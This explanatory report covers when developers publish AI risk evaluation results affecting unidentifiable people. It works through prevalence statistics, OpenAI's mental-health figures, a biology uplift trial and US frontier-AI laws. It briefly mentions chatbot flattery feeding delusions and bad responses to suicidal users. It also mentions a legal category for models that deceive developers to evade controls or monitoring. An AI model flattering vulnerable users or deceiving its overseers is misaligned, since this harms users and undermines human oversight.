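# When to publish AI evaluation results that show a risk to a population but not to identifiable people

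## What is a statistical risk result, and why can it not say who is affected?

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, for the ability to help with serious harm such as making a biological weapon. Some also measure how people use the models after release. The companies publish part of what they learn, most often in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which describes a model's testing and safeguards. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models and publish results.

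Some of these results give reason to think that harm will happen, or is already happening, to some people in a very large population, but no way to find out which people. A developer might learn that its model improves an amateur's odds of completing a step towards a weapon, or that a small fraction of conversations confirm a user's delusions, but it could not tell from either result whom to contact.

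A **statistical risk** is a probability or rate of harm across a population when nobody can yet tell who will be harmed. An **identified risk** is a risk to a particular known person, organisation or deployment that somebody could warn directly. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice. If the developer knows about the hospital, it can write to the hospital, and the risk is identified. If thousands of unknown firms have built the same faulty model into their products, the risk is statistical. The distinction depends on what the holder of the result knows, not on how severe or certain the harm is. For example, if a harm affects one in 10,000 people, it is almost certain to affect somebody among hundreds of millions of users.

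### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out by itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers in that industry body. Developers use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous capability at which they have promised stronger safeguards.

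The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score that allows comparison between models. A human uplift trial measures uplift, which is how much access to a model raises a person's success at a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. Researchers typically give one group the model and another group only those existing tools, such as internet search, and compare how far each gets. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to draw harmful output from the model or get around its safeguards. They can adapt to what they find, which a benchmark can't do, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that the exercise normally ends as soon as harmful content appears. It therefore doesn't show whether anyone could act on the content, or whether a web search would have served them just as well.

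Analysts measure live use by running a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) over real conversations. They report a prevalence, which is the share of users, messages or model runs in which some condition or behaviour occurs. This isn't strictly a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it records what happens rather than what a model could do, but it produces statistical risk results in their plainest form.

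None of the four kinds of test directly measures harm in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what happens afterward. One medical study it cites examined more than 300,000 real interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Partly for such reasons, a result may not contain a rate. In 2025 several developers announced only that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution.

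### Three reasons why nobody can be named

*The harm lies in the future.* An uplift trial might find that novices with a model get much further through a weapons-related task than novices without one. (*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic ran a controlled trial of help with acquiring and planning bioweapons for its Claude 4 model report.) If the effect is real, some future person with bad intentions has a better chance of succeeding. But that person may not have formed the intention yet, and who the victims are depends on a time and place that nobody has chosen.

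Better data cannot identify the people involved, because who they will be is not yet determined. A larger trial would narrow the uncertainty about the effect. It might also show which skills the model supplies, and so which defences need work, but it would not identify anyone. Monitoring after release can catch a particular user attempting misuse, but even then the developer quite possibly cannot identify a victim.

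*The detector is too inaccurate.* In this case, the affected people exist and have already typed their messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a footnote, OpenAI compares detecting such users to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, so the estimate does not come with a reliable list of users.

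The arithmetic is worth doing once. Suppose a test catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy. (These numbers are an illustration, not OpenAI's.) Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test finds 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. So fewer than one in a hundred of the people on the list has the disease. In general, if *p* is the prevalence, *s* the share of true cases that the test catches (its recall) and *f* the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, then

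precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where precision is the share of flagged people who really are sick. When *p* is tiny, the false alarms swamp everything else.

A test can give an accurate estimate of how many people are affected even when it makes too many errors to identify them. The test flagged 1.0098% of the population. An analyst who knows that *f* is 1% and *s* is 99% can subtract *f* from that figure, divide by the difference between *s* and *f*, and recover the true prevalence of 0.01% without learning anything about any individual. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in these rates. If the analyst had put the false-alarm rate at 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate would have been about twice as high. OpenAI similarly warns that, because the conditions it measures are so rare, small differences in measurement can change its reported numbers significantly.

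Better data and better detectors can reduce this problem, but the improvement needed is large. For even half of the flags in the example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 10,000. Chats also often contain little evidence of risk. OpenAI describes the signals as sometimes subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation, and it has been working on getting ChatGPT to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. A company can also set its detector more strictly so that most flags are right, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. It may identify a few users in danger and know about the rest only as an estimated percentage of users.

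*The developer measured only totals.* In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

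They chose a tool, introduced in *Clio* (2024), that finds patterns in conversations with Claude without identifying the people who had them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from the summaries this kind of tool produces, describes the steps. A language model writes a short description of each chat, under instructions to leave out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards clusters with few chats or few users (fewer than 50 chats, for example). Another model then checks each cluster's summary for leaked identities and rates it from one to five.

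In the Claude study, a model rated each relevant conversation separately before anyone added up the ratings. Each rating was therefore tied to a particular conversation at that stage, but the study's design kept the researchers from tracing it back to a person. Tracing the ratings wouldn't require better data, only a decision to do it, but a great many people whose conversations were ordinary would lose some privacy as a result.

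Removing the privacy protection might also fail to show who was harmed, because the detector is inaccurate. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom reveals a user's values and a person who acts on bad advice may never come back to mention it. Their classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is good agreement for a survey, but it could still mistake a moderate case for a severe one.

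### Why the deployment can be unknown too

A developer that cannot name the person at risk often cannot name the product involved either, so it cannot leave the firm that runs the product to find the affected users.

Many customers reach a model through another company's service, such as Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from many developers. *Data protection*, part of the documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls. The developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or what customers type and receive. For some models, Amazon keeps this traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it does not share the retained material with the model's developer. However, AWS's *Data retention* says that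 certain models are available only to customers who accept a setting that lets Amazon pass their data to the developer. Whether a developer can see customer data therefore depends partly on contracts, which can change.

Selling directly gives a developer only limited help in identifying who is affected. When other companies' software calls OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, allows for such gaps. Its question about a model's top five enterprise users covers only the channels "for which the developer has usage data".

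A developer who releases a model with open weights publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run it on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese model developer Z.AI co-wrote, acknowledges that after release a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source. Users can remove the safeguards and pass the altered copy on. No one can recall the copies already downloaded, and a corrected version protects only those who install it. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw in such a model has no customer list to write to, so a public notice may be the only way to reach the people running it.

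### Four things the holder of a result can do

"Disclosure" covers several acts that are easy to run together.

A developer or institute can tell the public about a risk result in a model report, a paper or an announcement. It can also tell a regulator in confidence. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office. A third option is to tell trusted experts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend one form of this tiered disclosure: developers leave sensitive details out of the public report where necessary, give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Finally, a developer can warn one person. OpenAI already sends safety notifications to parents about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related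 work* (2026), it planned to let adults name a trusted contact who would receive similar notices.

Unlike a published rate, a personal warning requires knowing who is affected, and it has to meet a different standard of accuracy. A mistaken notification gives a parent false and alarming information about a particular child, whereas a published percentage can be about right even if thousands of individuals were misclassified. So OpenAI can reasonably warn some families and publish a rate that covers everyone else.

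The other acts serve different purposes. A regulator may be able to press for a change to the product, and experts can check the developer's reasoning, but only publication lets users decide for themselves whether to carry on as before. It also lets people identify some of those affected. Someone who reads that long conversations with a chatbot sometimes feed delusions may recognise this in a brother or friend whom no classifier would have picked out. Publication is less desirable when the harm lies in the future and depends on someone misusing the product, because that person can also read the results. When should a developer or public institute tell the public about a risk if it has no way to warn the person who will be harmed?

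## How does a test rate become an estimate of people harmed?

When to publish depends partly on how many people a result puts at risk, and an evaluation rarely supplies that number. Evaluators usually report a rate, such as the share of test cases in which the model responded badly. Estimating how many people are harmed requires multiplying that rate by several other quantities, most of which come from outside the test and may not have been measured.

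For harm to a product's own users, the calculation has four links:

people harmed = *N* × *r* × *b* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of people who use the product over some period, and *r* is the share of them who bring it a risky situation, such as a suicidal crisis. *b* is how often the model responds badly in that situation, and *h* is the chance that harm follows a bad response. Strictly, *h* should be the chance of harm after a bad response minus the chance after a good one, because some people in a crisis will come to harm whatever a chatbot tells them.

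Companies know *N* fairly well. Classifiers that run over live conversations estimate *r*, and sometimes *b*. Tests before release measure *b*, but the value depends on whom the testers imitate. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to state the context of use because one test may represent a typical user who asks once, and another a malicious user who tries the same question in hundreds of ways. Evaluations nearly always leave out *h*. To measure it, researchers would have to follow people after they close the chat and compare them with similar people who got a different response.

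### Counting people in a risky situation

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures that can be used for *r*. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently put *N* at about 800 million users a week. Multiplying gives about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

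OpenAI described such conversations as "extremely rare", while much of the press emphasized the count. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported critics' reply that even a small percentage may amount to hundreds of thousands of people, and Moore, writing for the British radio station LBC, called the 1.2 million "staggering". *ChatGPT* (O'Dowd, 2025), a news item in the medical journal BMJ, had "more than a million users" in its headline. The percentage and the count are consistent with each other, but they suit different purposes. Someone who has to staff a crisis line needs the count, whereas the percentage is the right figure for judging what a typical conversation looks like.

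The unit affects how common a problem appears. OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which sounds seven times rarer than 0.07% of users. Gizmodo applied the message rate to the 18 billion messages that ChatGPT handles in a week and got 1.8 million messages, or roughly three for each of the 560,000 people in the user estimate. A weekly count of 1.2 million people could also mean a yearly total of 1.2 million, if the same people have these conversations every week, or more than 60 million, if they are different people each week. The true total is presumably in between, but the disclosure doesn't show where.

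Writers have kept using the October rates as ChatGPT has grown. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) applied the 0.15% to 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. A review article, *AI in Psychotherapy*, does the same with both rates. It also gives 2.4 million messages with signs of psychosis or mania out of 2.4 billion, though 0.01% of 2.4 billion is 240,000. Both calculations assume that *r* stayed the same while the user base and the model changed. OpenAI had cautioned that its estimates might change materially as users' behaviour changed and it refined its categories and methods.

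### When most of the flags are wrong

The counts also inherit the errors of the classifier behind them. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detector, so the figures that follow are assumptions. Suppose that the true prevalence is 0.07%, that the detector catches 90% of affected users (its sensitivity, another name for recall), and that it correctly passes over 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). With 800 million users, the results would look like this:

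| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the signs | 504,000 | 56,000 | 560,000 |
| Users without them | 799,440 | 798,640,560 | 799,440,000 |
| All users | 1,303,440 | 798,696,560 | 800,000,000 |

The detector flags about 1.30 million people, but only 39% of them show the signs. The apparent prevalence, which is the share of all users flagged, is 0.16%, more than twice the true prevalence.

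The same correction as for the rare disease applies here. In terms of sensitivity and specificity, it is:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the assumed figures, the numerator is 0.000629 and the denominator is 0.899, which gives a rate of 0.07%, or 560,000 people. The list of flagged users still has 1.30 million names, and the calculation does not identify which 800,000 of them were wrongly flagged.

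A small error in the specificity again moves the total a long way. If the real value were 99.95%, the same number of flags would imply about 1.0 million affected people. If it were 99.85%, they would imply about 115,000. To pin the specificity down to within 0.05 percentage points, reviewers would need to check the detector on roughly 15,000 users whom they already knew to be unaffected. (That is the usual formula for sampling error, and it assumes the reviewers make no mistakes.)

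False alarms at the assumed rate of 0.1% would by themselves exceed the 0.07% that OpenAI reported, so either its real detector has a lower false alarm rate or the company corrected the figure before publishing.

### Why the 91% score does not apply to the 1.2 million

OpenAI published a score that looks like the third link, *b*. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated evaluation rated the new GPT-5 model as compliant with the company's desired behaviour 91% of the time. That score alone does not justify applying the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million people, which would give 108,000 a week. A Sky News report that V2 Radio carried made a similar inference, going directly from the 91% score to the statement that "tens of thousands of people" were potentially seeing content that could worsen their mental health.

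Multiplying the 1.2 million by the 9% doesn't work, because the two figures come from different sets of conversations. OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to draw a bad response, to leave room for improvement, and warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It also rates responses on several safety conditions, so a response can presumably fail one of them without encouraging anyone to self-harm. The clinicians who scored responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

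The units don't match either. The score is a share of test conversations, while the 1.2 million are people, and a person may have one such conversation in a week or fifty. If the model failed independently in, say, 1% of conversations, someone who had fifty would have about a 40% chance of at least one failure. So although the hard test cases suggest that 108,000 is too high, repeated use could make it too low, and it isn't a safe upper limit.

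The calculation needs the failure rate in real conversations about suicide. OpenAI reported only how far that rate had fallen, by an estimated 65% since the version of GPT-5 it released in August 2025. A fall of 65% could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. With one conversation per person, the first would leave 42,000 people a week with a bad response and the second 420. (Patients face the same puzzle when they read that a drug cuts a risk by some percentage.)

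Improvement on the tests is a poor guide to improvement in live use. On the test for psychosis and other severe symptoms, the share of non-compliant responses fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%, but OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in live traffic. On the suicide test, the share fell from 23% to 9%, a relative drop of 61%, slightly less than the live estimate.

Steven Adler, who spent four years at OpenAI and led its product safety team for part of that time, criticised the disclosure in The New York Times a day after it came out. In his essay, which DT Next also published as *Moral hazard*, he called the statistics a small step and objected that OpenAI had omitted the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. He asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of safety data. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI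 Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* quotes him more warmly calling the release a "great first step", but still faulting it for coming "without comparison to rates from the past few months".

The objection applies more to *r* than to *b*. OpenAI gave before-and-after figures for the model's behaviour, although for live conversations it gave only the percentage reduction. It gave only one figure for how common the distress was, which can't show a trend. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer praised the company for publishing and hoped for updated data within six months or a year that would show whether the changes had lowered the prevalence. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes an older worry from Adler's newsletter, that AI companies will be more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. Raicu points out that the subtitle of OpenAI's post announces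 a reduction of 65% to 80% in undesired responses.

### Failures too rare for the test

Even if a developer fixed all this and tested on conversations that exactly resembled real ones, a small test could still miss a failure that mattered.

If an evaluator runs 1,000 independent conversations with a model whose true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound for a test with no failures. (Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound.) Seeing no failures is therefore decent evidence that the model fails less often than three times in 1,000. The true rate could still be anywhere below that, and a rate just under 0.3% would mean nearly 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.

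A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 test runs, yet it would happen about 100 times over 10 million uses. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Sampling error also affects results that include some failures, though less severely. ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, so a model that scores 87 may be no better.

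Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to close part of this gap. They observe that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Their method gets more information out of each query. Instead of recording whether one answer was bad, they estimate the probability *p*ᵢ that query *i* would draw a bad answer if someone asked it over and over. The chance of at least one bad answer across *n* queries is then

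1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

This can be large even when every *p*ᵢ is tiny. A few queries usually account for most of the risk, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They therefore plot the ten highest probabilities from a small test on a scale where they fall roughly along a straight line, and extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

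In tests that used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That seems accurate enough for a developer deciding whether to fix a flaw, but it is imprecise for estimating how many people the flaw will affect. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, and because it relies on ten data points, chance variation in the sample can skew the forecast.

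### Whether the model caused the distress

OpenAI's figures of 560,000 and 1.2 million are estimates of how many people showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT. They don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Platformer, citing the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, reports that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. With 800 million users, ChatGPT would receive many messages from suicidal people even if it had no effect on anyone's state of mind. Writing those messages may have helped some of them.

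The background rates don't show that ChatGPT is harmless, either. The share of young Americans who had suicidal thoughts in a year is too different from the share of users worldwide who expressed a suicide plan to a chatbot in a week for the two to be compared. A useful study would compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or compare the same people before and after they started.

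Clinical research has not yet supplied that comparison. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the health records of one large American medical system for cases in which talking to an AI had worsened a patient's psychosis. These were 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis and were most common among people in their first episode. The study describes this figure as converging with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the similarity means little because 0.013% is the share of diagnosed patients whose records mention harm from an AI, while 0.07% is the share of all users who show possible symptoms. Cases were frequent after the release of GPT-4o, which has a documented tendency to flatter and agree with its users, though the study acknowledges that its design cannot establish causation.

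Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a plausible mechanism in which a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with a chatbot's flattery and false statements to feed delusional ideas. They call this account provisional. If it is right, *h* varies widely between people, and an average over all users would hide a small group for whom the risk is high.

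The four-link formula also fits badly when harm develops gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes without any single response that looks unsafe. The formula assumes that harm follows from a "bad response", but in these cases there may be none for a test to record. OpenAI does test long conversations about self-harm, and estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them, but these tests are still shorter than a month of daily use.

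If *b* and *h* are each between 0.1% and 10%, an estimate based on the 1.2 million ranges from about one person harmed in a week to 12,000. OpenAI's disclosure does little to narrow that range.

### When the harm needs an attacker

Misuse requires a different calculation, because the victims are usually not the people typing:

extra victims = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × victims per success

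An uplift trial helps estimate only the middle term, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Laboratory studies cannot measure how many attempts there will be, and the number of victims of a successful biological attack could range from none to a great many.

The largest public trial of this kind with hands-on laboratory work shows how difficult even the middle term is to estimate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a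 sample came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which 4 of 77 people finished with the models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 finished without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about as consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances to a quarter as with the models multiplying them by two and a half.

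The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, but the work turned out to be much harder than they expected. At the rates they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

After seeing how few people finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to the AI models raises success on a typical task of this sort by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Participants with the models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of those participants, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.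 However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Together, these results are fairly good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold rise in success on a typical task, but they are consistent with both a doubling and no effect. Reporting only the headline comparison, 5.2% against 6.6%, might lead readers to believe that the models had been shown to be useless to novices, which the data don't support.

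The result applies to the people and models in the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, so a novice using the ordinary public products might have got less help. But the participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in how to use AI, and a more skilled user might have got more. The researchers also simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, so succeeding in the trial was easier than completing the whole project would be. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, became available only in the last weeks of the trial, which ended on 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and it doesn't cover models released since then.

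## What does the law require developers to make public?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the models that take the most computing power to train. These laws cover catastrophes that a model might help cause in a single event, but not harm that occurs across many separate conversations. They would not have required OpenAI to publish its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. If OpenAI had run a bioweapons uplift trial as part of its regular assessment of a new model, however, it would have had to publish at least a summary of the result. In the European Union, a voluntary code covers a wider set of risks but attaches a condition to publication.

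In these texts, the duty to disclose depends on the size and kind of the possible harm, whether the developer is releasing a model, and what publication might reveal. None of them makes the duty depend on whether anyone can identify the people at risk.

### What California publishes and what it keeps confidential

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reproduces the act as the state filed it, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has another unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

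The act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller company's report only has to give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. The framework is another public document, which explains how the developer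 sets capability thresholds, tests against them and applies safeguards. The developer can include everything required in the transparency report in its model report.

The act leaves the content of the assessments largely to the developer. The developer must summarise the assessments it conducts under its own framework, but the act prescribes no test, sample size or format for the results. A developer with a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues could perhaps report the two success rates without the confidence interval. The act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that presented the two rates as proof that the model gives novices no help might break that rule, at least if the developer knew the smallest effect the trial could detect.

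The timing of the duty to publish matters for statistical results because prevalence in live use can only be measured after release. The duty arises when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model therefore has no duty to publish until release. If it discovers the capability six months after release and doesn't change the model, the act doesn't require a new transparency report.

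Companies also use powerful models in their own research, sometimes for months before selling them. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes this provision and links to a portal for confidential submissions. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The public can't see the results of these assessments but can read how a company says it assesses internal risks, because the framework must cover that.

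A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office may pass a report on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the act does not require anyone to publish it or to warn the people affected. The Legislature justified the secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

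The public gets an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents that the office has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports. If the office reviews an incident just after one report comes out, almost a year could pass before the next report covers it. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, it will be hard to describe them usefully without revealing which company was involved. The report does not have to mention the internal-use summaries.

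### Why a million bad conversations do not count as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

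This definition requires a risk of harm to at least 51 people, but they don't have to be identifiable, and nobody needs to have been hurt yet. A model that makes a biological attack more likely can therefore meet it.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm spread across separate users. Suppose that a chatbot's bad responses contributed to 1,000 deaths a year, each after a different conversation, and that a second model created a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 10,000 people. The second model would cause an average of ten deaths a year, but only it could pose a catastrophic risk under the act, because no single incident involving the first kills more than one person. Removing the single-incident rule would probably not change this, since encouraging a suicide doesn't obviously fit any of the three kinds of conduct.

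A company can notice a pattern of harm among its users and correct the model after the first cases, whereas a mass attack may give no second chance. This difference is a reason to have a special rule for catastrophes, but it doesn't explain why the public should hear nothing about patterns of harm among users.

The act gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so developers will have to judge whether an estimate as uncertain as Hong and colleagues' shows a material risk.

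Developers may also invoke an exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. An uplift trial makes a similar comparison, but it measures whether people succeed, not whether the information is available elsewhere. A model that spots a novice's mistakes at the laboratory bench could raise the success rate even if every fact it mentions is on the web. So a developer could not dismiss an uplift result merely by showing that the written instructions are easy to find.

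The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower, because it mostly requires that harm has already happened. One category covers accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) when this results in death or bodily injury. Another covers losing control of a model when this causes death or bodily injury. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been injured, the theft does not fall into the first category, even though it creates a statistical risk for anyone the thieves might later attack.

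The remaining category requires no injury. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. If a model deceived its testers in 2% of runs of a test built to provoke deception, the result would not be an incident, and the public would learn of it, if at all, through the summary published at release. The developer might have to report the same behaviour to the state within 15 days if it occurred during ordinary research work.

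The act also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The more natural reading is that "specific" describes the danger and does not require employees to know who is at risk, since the provision names only the public as the party under threat. This provision covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it does not protect an employee who takes a test result to a newspaper.

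### What a developer may redact

A developer may redact documents it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another federal or state law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

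For an uplift trial, the public safety ground would presumably let a developer withhold the laboratory steps at which the model helped most, as long as it said that it had removed technical details and explained why. Privacy law might justify removing passages from users' conversations. The act does not list scientific uncertainty, embarrassment, or the fact that nobody can say who will be harmed as grounds for redaction. A developer worried about public alarm might argue that preventing it is a matter of public safety, which the act does not define, but the developer would have to show that the redaction was necessary.

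The duty to justify redactions does not seem to cover what a large developer leaves out of a summary. The developer has to publish only summaries of its assessments, so it could omit the confidence interval without redacting anything or having to explain why. Unlike a blacked-out line, the omission would not show readers that something is missing.

California also has no routine check on whether a redaction was necessary. The company keeps the unredacted version, and SB 53 does not require it to send the state a copy. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A user who was harmed therefore cannot use the act to penalise a company for leaving a risk out of its report.

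### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of the text of California's law, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident and the grounds for redaction. All three laws therefore do not cover harm that happens to users one at a time. As of October 2026, neither the New York law nor the Illinois law has taken effect.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, given in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that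 it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

New York also gives its regulator slightly more control over the information. A large developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it need only specify a reasonable schedule. New York's annual reports, which begin in 2028, are to include anonymised incident data and any other information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office might use that clause to publish information about risks from internal use or patterns that fall short of an incident, but it could not include anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

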